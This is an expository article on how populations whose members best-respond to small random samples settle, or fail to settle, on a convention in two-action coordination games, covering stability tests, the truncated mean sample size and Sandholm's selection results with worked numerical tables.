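# Finite-sample learning in games and whether populations coordinate

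## Coordination games and agents who learn from samples

In a coordination game, each participant does best by doing what the others do. Drivers keep to one side of the road for this reason, and traders accept a currency because other traders accept it. Such games have more than one workable arrangement, so game theorists have long asked which one a population will settle on, and whether it must settle on any. The answer depends largely on what people know when they choose, and in a large population they often know little more than what they saw in a few chance encounters.

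Suppose the members of a trade exchange drawings in one of two file formats, a and b, and an exchange works only if both members use the same format. A newcomer doesn't know how common each format is, so she asks three colleagues what they use and picks the format that would have served her best with those three. The next newcomer does the same with three other colleagues. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2025), in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, proved that if every newcomer asks the same number of colleagues, at least two, a large population ends up with a single format from almost every starting point. If some newcomers ask a few colleagues and others ask a great many, both formats can survive indefinitely, and some exchanges keep failing.

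### The standard game

The model describes the situation with one positive number, u. Two agents meet at random. Each receives u if both play a, 1 if both play b, and 0 if they play different actions.

| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays a** | u | 0 |
| **Agent plays b** | 0 | 1 |

This game has three Nash equilibria, which are states in which nobody could gain by changing only their own action. Two are conventions, one where everyone plays a and one where everyone plays b. The third is a mixed equilibrium, where both actions pay the same, so nobody has a reason to switch. On average, action a pays u·p and action b pays 1 − p, where p is the share of the population that plays a, so the two are equal when p = 1/(1+u).

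With u = 1.2, the mixed equilibrium lies at p = 0.45. The more valuable action, a, has the smaller share because its larger payoff for matching makes up for rarer matches. Two agents who meet at this equilibrium mismatch almost half the time, and the average payoff is about 0.55, compared with 1 under the worse of the two conventions.

Real payoffs seldom have zeros off the diagonal, but assuming zeros there loses no generality when the question is which action agents choose. An agent comparing a with b needs to know how much a gains over b against an a-player, and how much b gains over a against a b-player. The number u is the first gain divided by the second. Arigapudi and colleagues give the reduction in their online appendix. It starts from any two-action symmetric coordination game, subtracts b's payoff against an a-player from both payoffs against an a-player, and subtracts a's payoff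 against a b-player from both payoffs against a b-player. It then divides everything by the one nonzero payoff left in the b column. These steps don't change the agent's choice, because each subtraction shifts the payoffs of both actions equally and the division only changes the units.

The reduction does discard information about welfare, so u > 1 no longer implies that people are better off when everyone plays a.

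### Risk dominance and q-dominance

*Sampling best response dynamics and deterministic equilibrium selection* (Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux, 2015) supplies the two measures of strength that the literature relies on, as well as a game that illustrates the point about welfare. Action b pays 4 against another b-player and nothing against an a-player. Action a is the safe choice, paying 3 against a b-player and slightly more, say 3.2, against an a-player. Everyone would be better off under the b convention, earning 4 instead of 3.2. The reduction leaves the payoffs against an a-player at 3.2 and 0, but changes those against a b-player from 3 and 4 to 0 and 1. So u = 3.2, and in the standard form a looks like much the better convention.

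For predicting behaviour, u = 3.2 is the right summary. An agent who thinks others are split evenly between a and b expects an average payoff of 3.1 from a and 2 from b. Action a is therefore risk-dominant, meaning that it does best against an even split. In the standard game, a is risk-dominant whenever u exceeds 1, and b is risk-dominant whenever u is below 1.

The concept of q-dominance replaces the arbitrary benchmark of an even split with a share q that can vary. An action is q-dominant if it is the only best response whenever at least a share q of the others play it. (Morris, Rob and Shin introduced the idea in 1995 as p-dominance, but here p already denotes the population state.) In the standard game, a is q-dominant exactly when q > 1/(1+u), and b exactly when q > u/(1+u). With u = 3.2, these thresholds are about 0.24 and 0.76. So a is 1/4-dominant, which means it is the better choice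 once a quarter of the population plays it, however attractive it might be for everyone to play b. Action b is the better choice only when more than three quarters play b.

A smaller q makes q-dominance a stronger property. Both actions of a coordination game are 1-dominant, since each is the best reply when everyone else plays it. Risk dominance is q-dominance with q = 1/2. A 0-dominant action would be best whatever others did, so there would be no coordination problem.

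### How newcomers choose

Arigapudi and colleagues study a population so large that chance averages out and only the share of agents playing each action matters. Agents leave at a constant rate, whatever action they play, and a newcomer replaces each one. This rate is 1 when the unit of time is the average stay. A newcomer with sample size k observes the actions of k randomly drawn agents, adopts the action that would have earned the most against them, and keeps it until she leaves. The mathematics is the same if agents stay forever and reconsider their actions at random moments, as in Oyama and colleagues' version.

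Write w(p) for the probability that a newcomer chooses a when a share p of the population plays a. Over a short interval dt, a fraction dt of the population leaves. A share p of the leavers were playing a, and a share w(p) of their replacements take it up. The net change in p is therefore (w(p) − p)·dt, or

dp/dt = w(p) − p.

What remains is to find w. Let X be the number of a-players in a sample of size k. Against that sample, action a would have earned u·X in total and action b would have earned k − X. The newcomer prefers a if u·X is at least k − X, which rearranges to

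X ≥ k/(u+1).

Here a wins ties, a convention that makes no difference to the main theorems. Each of the k draws finds an a-player with probability p, so X follows a binomial distribution. Newcomers may differ in how many others they see. If a share θ(k) of them draw samples of size k, then

w(p) = Σ θ(k) · Pr(X(k, p) ≥ k/(u+1)),

where the sum runs over all the sample sizes in use and X(k, p) is the number of successes in k independent trials that each succeed with probability p.

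Suppose u = 1.2 and 40 per cent of the population plays a. A newcomer who sees ten others picks a if at least 10/2.2 ≈ 4.5 of them play it, which means five or more. The binomial probability of this is 37 per cent. A newcomer who sees only one agent copies that agent, and so picks a with probability 40 per cent. If half of the newcomers see ten agents and half see one, w(0.4) is the average of the two probabilities, a little over 38 per cent.

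At p = 0.4, b is the better action because the share playing a is below the mixed equilibrium of 0.45. More than a third of the newcomers still choose a. They reason correctly from what they saw, but they treat the sample as if it were the population. They also consider only the present, so nobody picks a in the hope of drawing others towards it. They do know the game's payoffs and see what others do, unlike agents under payoff sampling, who try each action a few times and choose based on the results.

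### Reading stability off a graph

Because the state is a single number, a plot of w(p) against p with the 45-degree line added can replace most of the algebra. p rises where the curve lies above the line, because newcomers there choose action a more often than the leavers did, and falls where the curve lies below it. The population is at a stationary state where the two meet, since w(p) = p there.

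Both conventions are stationary because when everyone plays the same action, every sample contains only that action. The curve therefore runs from the bottom left corner to the top right. It never slopes downwards, because agents see a more often when more of the population plays it. The remaining questions are where the curve crosses the diagonal between those corners, and in which direction.

Suppose the curve crosses the line from above to below, so that its slope at the crossing is less than 1. If an accident adds two percentage points to the share playing a, the share of newcomers who choose a rises by less than two points, and the population's share falls back toward the crossing. This state is asymptotically stable, meaning that a population that starts near it stays near it and eventually returns to it. If the curve instead crosses from below to above with a slope of 1.5, two extra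 points among the incumbents produce three extra points among the newcomers, so the population moves further away and the state is unstable. The same test applies at the two ends of the graph, but on one side only. The state where everyone plays b is asymptotically stable if the curve lies below the line just to the right of 0, and the state where everyone plays a is asymptotically stable if the curve lies above the line just to the left of 1.

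Because the population's state moves along a line, there must be an unstable state between any two stable ones, and it separates the starting points that lead to each. The population cannot cycle, since it would have to pass through the same state in both directions, so it always converges to some stationary state. Theorists call a stable state almost globally stable if it attracts nearly every starting point.

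The simplest case is a population in which every newcomer sees exactly one other agent. She copies what she sees, whatever the value of u, so w(p) = p and the curve coincides with the 45-degree line. Every state is stationary, but none is asymptotically stable, because the population stays wherever a disturbance leaves it. Payoffs have no effect, so a population that inherits a 30–70 split between two formats keeps it even if one format is ten times as valuable.

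In a finite population, the same rule produces drift. Sandholm (2001), in *Almost global convergence to p-dominant equilibrium*, calls evolution in this case "essentially random". The expected share of each action in the next period equals its current share. The population eventually reaches one convention or the other by chance, and the probability that it reaches a equals the initial share of a-players. If 30 of 100 agents start out playing a, all 100 will end up playing a with probability 0.3.

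### Where the model came from

The form of the sampling rule used here also comes from Sandholm's paper. In earlier evolutionary models, such as that of Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), a revising player learns the exact distribution of actions in the population and responds to it. Sandholm thought this assumption was a poor fit for players who are short-sighted and follow simple rules, since precise information about a whole population is hard or costly to get. In his model, one randomly chosen player at a time samples k ≥ 2 others and best responds to their current actions, whereas players in Peyton Young's models sample from a record of past play. Sandholm gave everyone the same k, but Oyama and colleagues later let the sample size vary from one revision to the next, with distribution θ.

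Two years after Sandholm, Osborne and Rubinstein (2003) reached nearly the same idea from a different starting point, with elections in mind, in *Sampling Equilibrium, with an Application to Strategic Voting*. They wanted players to rely only on "hard" information, which they have observed, and not on "soft" information, which they deduce by assuming that everyone else is rational. They also wanted to avoid specifying who observes whom and in what order, so they defined the resting point of the process without modeling the process itself. In a sampling equilibrium, players respond to samples of size k from the population, and the distribution of their responses matches the distribution from which the samples came. With a single type of player and two actions, this condition is w(p) = p. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such state exists, but determining whether a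 population would ever reach it, or return to it after a disturbance, requires studying the dynamics.

Osborne and Rubinstein's application to voting shows that small samples can also have large effects outside coordination games. Voters choose between a left, a centre and a right candidate, and each voter sees the intentions of two others. A left-wing voter who sees one vote for the centre and one for the right concludes that her own candidate is out of the race, and votes for the centre. A right-wing voter does the same after seeing one vote for the centre and one for the left. Osborne and Rubinstein find exactly one equilibrium. If the two wings are equally large, the centrist wins when more than a seventh of voters are natural supporters. When a fifth of voters naturally support the centrist and two fifths support each wing, their equations give the centrist about 39 per cent of the vote.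 A centrist with no natural supporters gets no votes, because no voter then sees a centre vote that would prompt her to switch.

### Why theorists expected mixtures to collapse

Most game theorists would have regarded a lasting mixture of a and b as a curiosity. In *Tenable strategy blocks and settled equilibria*, Myerson and Weibull (2015) state the common view that if people often play a coordination game in familiar cultural settings, "the mixed equilibrium appears very unlikely". They build on Schelling's observation that one solution may stand out from the others, and on Lewis's account of precedent, in which people coordinate today because everyone knows how they coordinated before. They make an exception for rational players who meet once and share no history or culture, for whom the mixed equilibrium may be a reasonable prediction.

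The formal argument that mixed equilibria are unstable rests on small errors in belief that reinforce themselves. Echenique and Edlin (2004), in *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements*, explain this with the battle of the sexes, a game in which two people want to choose alike but prefer different options, O and B. In the mixed equilibrium, one plays O with probability 1/3 and the other with probability 2/3, and both are indifferent between the options. If each comes to think the other is very slightly more likely to choose O, both strictly prefer O and choose it for certain. Each then sees the other choose O and expects it more strongly the next time, so they never return to the mixed equilibrium. The initial error can arise by chance, because two players at the mixed equilibrium both choose O in two rounds out of nine on average, and a run of such rounds will eventually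 occur.

The theorem behind the example covers games with any number of players in which a higher action by one makes higher actions more attractive to the rest. It assumes only that players respond to their current beliefs without looking ahead, and that they do not lower their expectations after seeing play at least as high as anything they had thought possible. Echenique and Edlin credit Crawford with the first work on the question, and similar results for several specific learning rules existed by the time they wrote. Biologists' criteria also favor the two conventions, which are evolutionarily stable, over the mixed equilibrium, which fails even weaker versions of that test.

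If newcomers knew p exactly, they would all choose b when p was below 1/(1+u) and a when it was above. The curve on the graph would then be a step that crosses the 45-degree line vertically, from below to above, which is as unstable as a crossing can be. Very large samples round off the corners of the step but leave the crossing steep. Kaniovski and Young proved in 1995 that with large enough samples the population goes to one convention or the other from almost every starting point.

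These results are correct, but they apply to the mixed Nash equilibrium, or to agents informed well enough that their behaviour changes sharply close to it. Under sampling, a stationary mixture need not lie at 1/(1+u), and Arigapudi and colleagues observe that the stable mixtures in their model typically do not. At such a state one action pays more than the other, but the population stays there because enough newcomers keep drawing samples that favour the action that pays less.

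## How often a rare action is seen, and when one sighting is enough

When nearly everyone plays b, the convention survives only if the few a-players leave faster than newcomers choose a. The rate at which newcomers choose a depends on how many of them see an a-player and how many of those then choose a. Both are easy to calculate because, near a convention, almost every sample contains the rare action once or not at all.

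### The chance of a sighting

Suppose a share ε of the population plays a and everyone else plays b. A newcomer who sees k others misses the a-players altogether with probability (1 − ε)^k, so she sees at least one with probability

1 − (1 − ε)^k ≈ kε.

The product kε is the average number of a-players in a sample. It slightly overstates the chance of seeing any, because a sample with two a-players counts twice toward the average. Such samples are rare. A sample of k contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs of agents, and both members of a given pair play a with probability ε², so the chance of two or more sightings is at most ε²·k(k − 1)/2. Halving ε roughly halves the chance of at least one sighting and cuts the chance of two or more to about a quarter.

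With ε = 1%, a newcomer who sees one other agent meets an a-player 1 per cent of the time. One who sees five meets at least one a-player 4.9 per cent of the time, and two or more only about once in a thousand samples. One who sees a hundred has a 63 per cent chance of meeting at least one and a 26 per cent chance of meeting two or more. The approximation kε would put the first of these chances at 100 per cent, which is far too high because kε isn't small. If only one agent in 10,000 plays a, the approximation works for samples of a hundred too: just under 1 per cent of them contain an a-player, and about one in 20,000 contains two. Stability against small disturbances concerns arbitrarily small ε, so the approximation is good enough for any fixed sample size.

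### When a sighting changes the choice

Take a sample with one a-player and k − 1 b-players. Against it, action a would have earned u, from its single match, and action b would have earned k − 1. The newcomer therefore chooses a if u ≥ k − 1, that is, if

k ≤ u + 1.

In *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, Osawa (2026) states the same condition in terms of shares. In a sample of k, the share playing a can only be 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on. One sighting is enough when 1/k is at least 1/(1+u), the share at which the two actions have equal payoffs. This is also why results in this literature so often concern 1/k-dominant actions. Sandholm paired such an action with players who sample k others, so a single sighting always makes it the best response.

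Suppose that in two games every newcomer sees five others and 1 per cent of the population plays a. In both games, 4.9 per cent of newcomers see at least one a-player. In the first game, u = 5, so one a-player is enough to earn action a 5 against 4 for b, and all of these newcomers choose a. In the second, u = 1.2, so two a-players would earn action a only 2.4 against 3 for b, and a newcomer needs to see at least three. That happens about once in 100,000 samples, so roughly 5,000 times as many newcomers choose a in the first game as in the second.

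The cutoff can be just as sharp when the payoffs stay the same and the sample grows. In the game of Oyama and colleagues, where a is the safe choice and u = 3.2, a newcomer who sees one a-player among four estimates that a earns 3.05 on average and b earns 3, so she chooses a. If she sees one a-player among five, her estimates are 3.04 for a and 3.2 for b, so she chooses b. If 1 per cent of the population plays a, 3.9 per cent of newcomers choose a when they see four players, but only 0.1 per cent do when they see five.

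For u = 5 and ε = 1%, the chances are as follows.

| Sample size k | Chance of seeing a at all | Sightings needed to choose a | Chance of choosing a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1 | 4.9% |
| 6 | 5.9% | 1 (a tie, which a wins) | 5.9% |
| 7 | 6.8% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 4 | 0.004% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 17 | under one in a trillion |

Up to the cutoff, a larger sample makes a newcomer more likely to take up the rare action, because she has more chances to see it and one sighting is enough. Past the cutoff, she sees it more often, but a single sighting is too small a share of her sample to change her choice. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021) describe this trade-off in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, for buyers and sellers who can either insist on a good price or give way. They note that the cutoff rises as the payoffs become more lopsided.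 In a nearly balanced game, a single sighting moves only people with very small samples, and they may see too few rare actions to upset a convention.

### A test for convention b

Newcomers with k ≤ u + 1 choose a with probability of about kε. All others need at least two sightings, so their contribution is of order ε² and drops out when ε is small. Averaging over the sample sizes in use gives

w(ε) ≈ M·ε, where M = Σ kθ(k), summed over k ≤ u + 1.

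The share playing a changes at the rate w(ε) − ε, which is approximately (M − 1)·ε. Convention b is therefore unstable if M exceeds 1 and asymptotically stable if M is below 1.

Arigapudi and colleagues call M a truncated expectation, but "truncated mean sample size" is a plainer name. Newcomers above the cutoff u add zero to the sum but are still included in the number it is divided by. If half of the newcomers see three others, half see 1,000, and u = 5, then M is 1.5, compared with a mean of 3 among those below the cutoff and an ordinary mean of 501.5.

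M can be read as the average number of newcomers who choose a because they saw a particular a-player surrounded by b-players, much like the reproduction number of an infection. Over an average stay, as many newcomers arrive as there are agents in the population, so if each newcomer sees k others, an agent appears in k samples on average before leaving. M counts only the appearances in samples small enough that seeing one a-player is enough to make the newcomer choose a. The action spreads if M is greater than one.

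In the population with samples of three and 1,000, suppose again that 1 per cent play a. About 3 per cent of the newcomers with small samples choose a. Those with large samples see about ten a-players each but would need to see 167 to choose a, so none of them do. Half of all newcomers have small samples, so 1.5 per cent of the total choose a, while only 1 per cent of leavers were playing it. The share playing a therefore grows, at first by a factor of about 1.65 per average stay. If only 30 per cent of newcomers had small samples, M would be 0.9 and the a-players would die out.

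When everyone has the same sample size k ≥ 2, the test leaves no middle ground. M equals k if k ≤ u + 1, so b is unstable, and 0 otherwise, so b is stable. With mixed sample sizes, M can take any value in between. It helps to rewrite the condition M > 1 by subtracting the shares θ(k), which add up to 1, from both sides:

Σ (k − 1)·θ(k) over k ≤ u + 1 must exceed Σ θ(k) over k > u + 1.

Newcomers who see only one agent don't affect this comparison, because copying favours neither action. A newcomer who sees k agents, where k is at least 2 but below the cutoff, counts against the convention with weight k − 1. A newcomer whose sample is above the cutoff counts in its favour with weight 1. When u is strictly between 1 and 2, as in the running example u = 1.2, only newcomers who see two agents count against the convention, each with weight 1. Convention b is then unstable exactly when they outnumber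 the newcomers who see three or more.

In lopsided games, a small share of poorly informed newcomers can be enough to make b unstable. If some newcomers see k others, with k at or below the cutoff, and the rest see a great many, b is unstable once the first group makes up more than 1/k of all newcomers. With u = 1.2, the most disruptive sample size is two, and more than half of newcomers must have it. With u = 3.2, it is four, and more than a quarter must have it. Everyone would earn more under b in this second game, so a minority with small samples can destabilize the better convention even when most newcomers know almost exactly how common it is.

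If M is exactly 1, the terms of order ε cancel and the outcome depends on those of order ε². Suppose u = 5, half of the newcomers see two others and half see 1,000. The second half contributes a negligible amount to w(ε), so w(ε) is approximately ½·(2ε − ε²) = ε − ε²/2. This is slightly less than ε, so the a-players die out, though very slowly.

This analysis applies only near b. A population that moves away from b may go all the way to a or settle at a mixture, depending on the shape of the curve w farther from b.

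### Why convention a is harder to upset

Now suppose nearly everyone plays a, a share ε plays b, and u is still above 1. In a sample with one b-player and k − 1 a-players, b would have earned 1 and a would have earned u·(k − 1), so a does better if the sample includes even one a-player. A single sighting of b therefore changes the choice only if k = 1.

The truncated mean on this side is θ(1), the share of newcomers who see one other agent. It is below 1 unless every newcomer sees only one agent, so convention a is asymptotically stable for every other mix of sample sizes. Lowering the value of a doesn't change this as long as u stays above 1. When u is below 1, b has this guarantee instead.

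Copiers slow the recovery. Near a, the share of b-players shrinks at the rate 1 − θ(1). A small group of b-players halves in about 0.7 average stays if nobody copies, and in about seven average stays if 90 per cent of newcomers copy a single agent.

In one population with common payoffs, at least one convention is stable unless everyone copies. When two groups sample each other, the stability test uses the product of their truncated means. Both conventions can be unstable at once if the groups prefer different outcomes.

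### Ties

The condition for leaving b is k ≤ u + 1, and the condition for leaving a is k < 1/u + 1. One uses ≤ and the other < only because a wins ties. If b won them, the signs would be swapped.

The tie-breaking rule matters only when one sighting produces an exact tie. Near b, that requires k = u + 1, so u must be a whole number. Near a, it can't happen when u is above 1. Osawa discusses the case where u = 2 and agents take samples of three. Against a sample of one a-player and two b-players, each action earns a total of 2. If agents choose a when there is a tie, M is 3 and convention b is unstable. If they choose b, M is 0 and convention b is stable. In Osawa's model, agents usually but not always choose the better action, and they are equally likely to choose either of two tied actions. Half of the single sightings then lead agents to choose a, so M is 1.5 and convention b is still unstable.

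A fair coin has a stranger effect when u = 1 and everyone sees two others. A newcomer then chooses a for certain after seeing two a-players, and half of the time after seeing one of each, so

w(p) = p² + ½·2p(1 − p) = p.

This is the same rule as copying one agent at random, and every state is stationary. Arigapudi and colleagues write that their main theorems hold under any tie-breaking rule, but this case is an exception to their theorem on equal sample sizes. The exception disappears with the smallest change in u, which breaks the tie and lets one of the conventions take over.

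### When one observation covers several people

The arithmetic changes if a single observation can reveal the behaviour of a whole group. Arigapudi and colleagues analyse this case in a minimum-effort game, where N players each choose low or high effort. Low effort always gives a payoff of 1. High effort gives 2 − c if all the others also choose it and 1 − c if anyone doesn't, where c, between 0 and 1, is the cost of high effort. Newcomers see only the lowest effort in each of k randomly chosen rounds.

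Suppose nearly everyone chooses high effort. One slacker spoils a round for the whole group, so the chance that a newcomer sees a spoiled round is about N·k·ε instead of k·ε. With seven players and 1 per cent slackers, a newcomer who sees three rounds has a 19 per cent chance of seeing a spoiled one. If one of her k rounds was spoiled, she estimates that high effort will succeed with probability (k − 1)/k, and she switches to low effort if k is below 1/(1 − c). The high-effort convention is unstable when N times the truncated mean, with this new cutoff, exceeds 1. The cutoff is always above 1, so a newcomer who sees only one round switches if it was spoiled, whatever the value of c. In groups of seven, the convention is unstable if more than a seventh of newcomers see only one round.

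The low-effort convention faces no comparable threat. If a small fraction ε of players start choosing high effort, the change goes unseen unless all N players in a round are among them, which has probability ε^N. With seven players and ε = 1%, that is one round in 100 trillion.

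## When small samples lead a population to coordinate

A convention can withstand a few deviators and still fail to attract a population that starts far from it. Where a population ends up depends on the whole curve w(p), including the part between the two corners. When everyone has the same sample size, the curve has a simple shape, and a population that starts with both actions in use almost always ends up using only one.

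### Samples of two, three and more

Take u = 1.2 and let every newcomer see two others. If she sees one agent of each kind, a would have earned 1.2 and b would have earned 1, so she chooses a. She chooses b only if both agents play b, which gives w(p) = 1 − (1 − p)² and

dp/dt = 1 − (1 − p)² − p = p(1 − p).

The right-hand side is positive whenever both actions are in use, so action a takes over from any start except p = 0. This is the logistic equation, which is also used to model epidemics. The share of a-players rises from 1 per cent to 99 per cent in about 9.2 times the average stay.

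Now let every newcomer see three others. One a-player among them is no longer enough, since a would have earned 1.2 and b would have earned 2. Two are enough. The newcomer therefore follows the majority of her sample, so w(p) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ and

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The sign depends only on whether p is above or below one half, so the population converges on whichever action starts with a majority. An even split is stationary, but the curve crosses the diagonal there with a slope of 1.5, so any small disturbance grows. The higher value of a does not affect the outcome, because any u from 0.5 to just under 2 leads to the same majority rule. If 48 per cent of the population starts by playing a, the average payoff is 0.58 from a and 0.52 from b, yet the population moves to b.

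Larger samples change the tipping point, though not in a steady progression. For u = 1.2, it moves as follows.

| Sample size k | a-players needed in the sample | Starting share above which a wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 23% |
| 5 | 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 42% |
| 100 | 46 | 45% |

Samples with a small, even number of observations favour *a* because they can split equally, and *a* is the better choice when they do. As samples grow, equal splits become rarer and the tipping point approaches the mixed equilibrium, at about 45 per cent.

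### Why equal sample sizes rule out a lasting mixture

Every row of the table has at most one tipping point and no stable mixture. Arigapudi and colleagues prove, using only the slope of w, that this holds for every u and every common sample size above one. There is at most one stationary state between the two conventions, and any such state is unstable.

Let m be the number of a-players that a newcomer must see before she chooses a, which is k/(u+1) rounded up. Then w(p) is the probability of at least m successes in k trials. A small rise in p affects her choice only if it turns one of her draws from b to a and that draw is decisive. A draw is decisive when the other k − 1 draws contain exactly m − 1 a-players. Since any of the k draws could be the one that changes,

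w′(p) = k · Pr(X(k − 1, p) = m − 1).

The probability of exactly m − 1 successes in k − 1 trials is greatest when p = (m − 1)/(k − 1) and falls steadily on either side. The curve w therefore gets steeper up to that point and flatter after it.

A curve of this shape can cross the diagonal at most once between the corners. The difference w(p) − p is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, so two crossings in between would give it four zeros. The difference would then have to reach a peak or a trough between each neighbouring pair of zeros, so the slope of w would equal 1 at three different points. But the slope climbs to one peak and then declines, so it can equal 1 at most twice.

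Suppose there is a crossing at p\*. The curve rises by p\* between 0 and p\*, so its average slope there is 1, and the same holds between p\* and 1. If the slope at p\* were 1 or less, it would be even lower on the side of p\* away from its peak, and the average on that side would be below 1. This is a contradiction, so the slope at p\* must exceed 1, which makes the crossing unstable.

The fact about crossings comes from outside game theory. Green (1983), in *Fixed point properties of the binomial function*, applied it to signal detection and false alarms. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2025) give a short proof in *Uniqueness of Inflection Points in Binomial Exceedance Function Compositions* and illustrate it with a biased coin. If the coin can land on either side and is as likely to give at least m heads in k tosses as to give heads in a single toss, then m and k determine its bias. To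 show instability, their theorem on coordination uses a different method from the averaging argument. With samples of at least two, at least one convention is always stable, and two neighbouring stationary states cannot both be stable.

The curve w crosses the diagonal whenever m is at least 2 and at most k − 1, because its slope is then zero at both corners, so it starts out below the diagonal and ends up above it. If m = 1, which happens when k ≤ u + 1, the curve lies above the diagonal throughout and the population coordinates on a from every start. These results depend on the slope of w having a single peak. When newcomers differ in sample size, w is an average of several curves and its slope can have two peaks, so the argument no longer rules out a stable mixture.

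### Selection in finite populations

Some combinations of payoffs and sample size allow only one action to take over the population. Sandholm showed that this happens when an action a is 1/k-dominant and everyone samples k ≥ 2 others. Seeing one person play a is then enough to make someone choose it, so w(p) is at least 1 − (1 − p)^k, which exceeds p whenever some but not all of the population plays a.

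The result holds for any number of actions. If a is 1/k-dominant, one a-player in a sample of k players makes a the best response, however the other k − 1 players are divided among the other actions. Suppose twenty file formats are in use, a mismatch has a payoff of 0, and a match on any of nineteen formats has a payoff of at most 1. The twentieth format is 1/k-dominant if a match on it has a payoff greater than k − 1.

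In a finite population, a could still die out by bad luck before it spreads. By Sandholm's theorem, if a given positive share of players start with a, the probability that everyone ends up playing it approaches 1 as the population grows. The population need not be very large. While a is rare, it gains a player when a b-player revises and sees one of the few a-players, and it loses one when an a-player revises and sees only b. The gain is about k times as likely as the loss. The number of a-players therefore changes like the money of a gambler who has odds of k to 1 in her favour on every bet, so the chance that j initial a-players all disappear is at most (1/k)^j. With samples of two and 20 initial a-players, that is just under one in a million.

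Sandholm's exact calculations agree. With samples of two and at least 5 per cent of players starting with a (at least 20 players in a population of 381), the chance of failure is below one in a million in every population of 381 or more. With samples of five, a population of 161 is enough, because larger samples produce more sightings of a and each sighting is just as persuasive. If a 10 per cent chance of failure is acceptable, a population of 61 is enough with samples of two.

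Convergence is also permanent, since a convention is a stationary state. In models where rare random errors drive the selection, the population may take a very long time to reach the predicted convention, and it leaves repeatedly. But errors don't necessarily undo selection by sampling. Osawa proves that in a two-action game with a 1/k-dominant action and samples of k, there is a single resting point under logit choice at every level of error, and that this point approaches everyone playing a as the errors vanish.

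When all players use the same sample size, two is the only size that produces a unique winner in every two-action coordination game, apart from exactly balanced ones. It does so because one action in each of these games is risk-dominant. Samples of five produce a unique winner only if one action is at least four times as strong as the other in the standard game. The winning convention can also be the worse one. In the safe-choice game with u = 3.2 and samples of four, even if only 1 per cent of players start with the safe action, the population moves from nearly everyone earning 4 to the convention in which everyone earns 3.2.

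### How many poorly informed newcomers it takes

Not everyone needs to have a small sample. Oyama and colleagues found that a core of poorly informed newcomers can be enough, however well informed the others are. Suppose a is 1/k-dominant and a share θ(j) of newcomers see j others. The distribution of sample sizes is "k-good" if

Σ θ(j)·(1 − ((k − 1)/k)^j), summed over j ≤ k, exceeds 1/k.

The expression multiplying θ(j) is the chance that a sample of j contains an a-player when 1/k of the population plays a. The condition therefore requires that, at that share, newcomers with samples of at most k choose a often enough to more than replace the a-players who leave, even if no other newcomer chooses a. Oyama and colleagues prove that the share playing a then grows whenever both actions are in use, and approaches one.

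The proof treats states below and above p = 1/k separately. Below 1/k, it leaves out newcomers with samples larger than k. The remaining newcomers choose a if they see it at least once, and the chance of seeing it is a concave function of p that starts at zero. Since this function exceeds p at p = 1/k, concavity implies that it also exceeds p everywhere between 0 and 1/k.

Above 1/k, the newcomers with larger samples help as well. The mathematician Sergiu Hart suggested the argument for this. When a fair k-sided die is rolled j times, at least one face must come up j/k times or more, since otherwise the counts would add up to less than j. The k faces are equally likely to do this, so each has a chance of at least 1/k. One face can stand for "an a-player". When 1/k of the population plays a, a newcomer who sees j others therefore has a chance of at least 1/k of finding that at least 1/k of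 her sample plays a, in which case she chooses a. Her personal response curve is thus on or above the diagonal at 1/k. It crosses the diagonal only once between the corners, from below to above, so it stays above the diagonal for all p between 1/k and 1.

The table gives three ways to meet the condition. In the third column, some newcomers see exactly k others and the rest see any larger number. In the fourth, sample sizes from 1 to k are equally common. In the last, each newcomer has a small, independent chance of noticing each member of the population, which produces a Poisson distribution of sample sizes. Newcomers who notice nobody don't revise, and the mean excludes them.

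| k | u must exceed | Share needed with sample k | Share needed, spread evenly over 1 to k | Highest mean sample, Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 66.7% | 80.0% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 47.4% | 62.8% | 3.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 36.6% | 51.3% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 29.7% | 43.3% | 6.7 |
| 10 | 9 | 15.4% | 24.2% | 14.1 |

In the safe-choice game, then, the population coordinates on the safe action, a, if 37 per cent of newcomers see four others. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If everyone else knows p exactly and u = 3.2, any share above 35.9 per cent is enough. A share of 25 per cent already makes the other convention unstable, so between 25 and 35.9 per cent the population leaves that convention without fully coordinating on a.

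The Poisson case shows that the average sample size is a poor guide to whether the safe action wins. The safe action wins from every start if the Poisson parameter (the mean before excluding newcomers who see nobody) is below about 4.97. Close to that limit, newcomers who see anyone see five players on average, but 44 per cent of them see four or fewer. If every newcomer saw exactly five, the safe action would win only from a starting share above 13 per cent.

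### Eliminating actions in stages

Even when a game with three or more actions has no 1/k-dominant action, it may be possible to predict which action the population will coordinate on. Oyama and colleagues illustrate this with a game that Peyton Young introduced in 1993. The entries are the payoffs to the player choosing the row action.

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 6 | 0 | 0 |
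| **Action 2** | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| **Action 3** | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Each action is the best reply to itself, so there are three conventions. If newcomers knew the exact population state, a population that started near a convention would converge to it.

Suppose instead that every newcomer sees two others. No action is 1/2-dominant. Action 2 is not, because against an even split between 2 and 3 it earns 6 while action 3 earns 6.5. Action 3 is not, because against an even split between 1 and 3 it earns 4 while action 2 earns 5. Action 1 is never the best reply when at least half of the others play 2 or 3, because it then earns at most 3 while action 2 earns at least 5. A newcomer therefore chooses action 1 only if both players she sees are playing it. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the shares of the three actions, then dx₁/dt = x₁² − x₁, which is negative whenever 0 < x₁ < 1, so action 1 dies out unless everyone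 starts out playing it.

In the game that remains, action 3 is 1/2-dominant, so a newcomer who sees one player of each kind chooses 3. By the same reasoning, action 3 should displace action 2. Theorists call an action "iterated 1/2-dominant" if it survives such a sequence of eliminations, or "iterated 1/k-dominant" if the threshold at every stage is 1/k.

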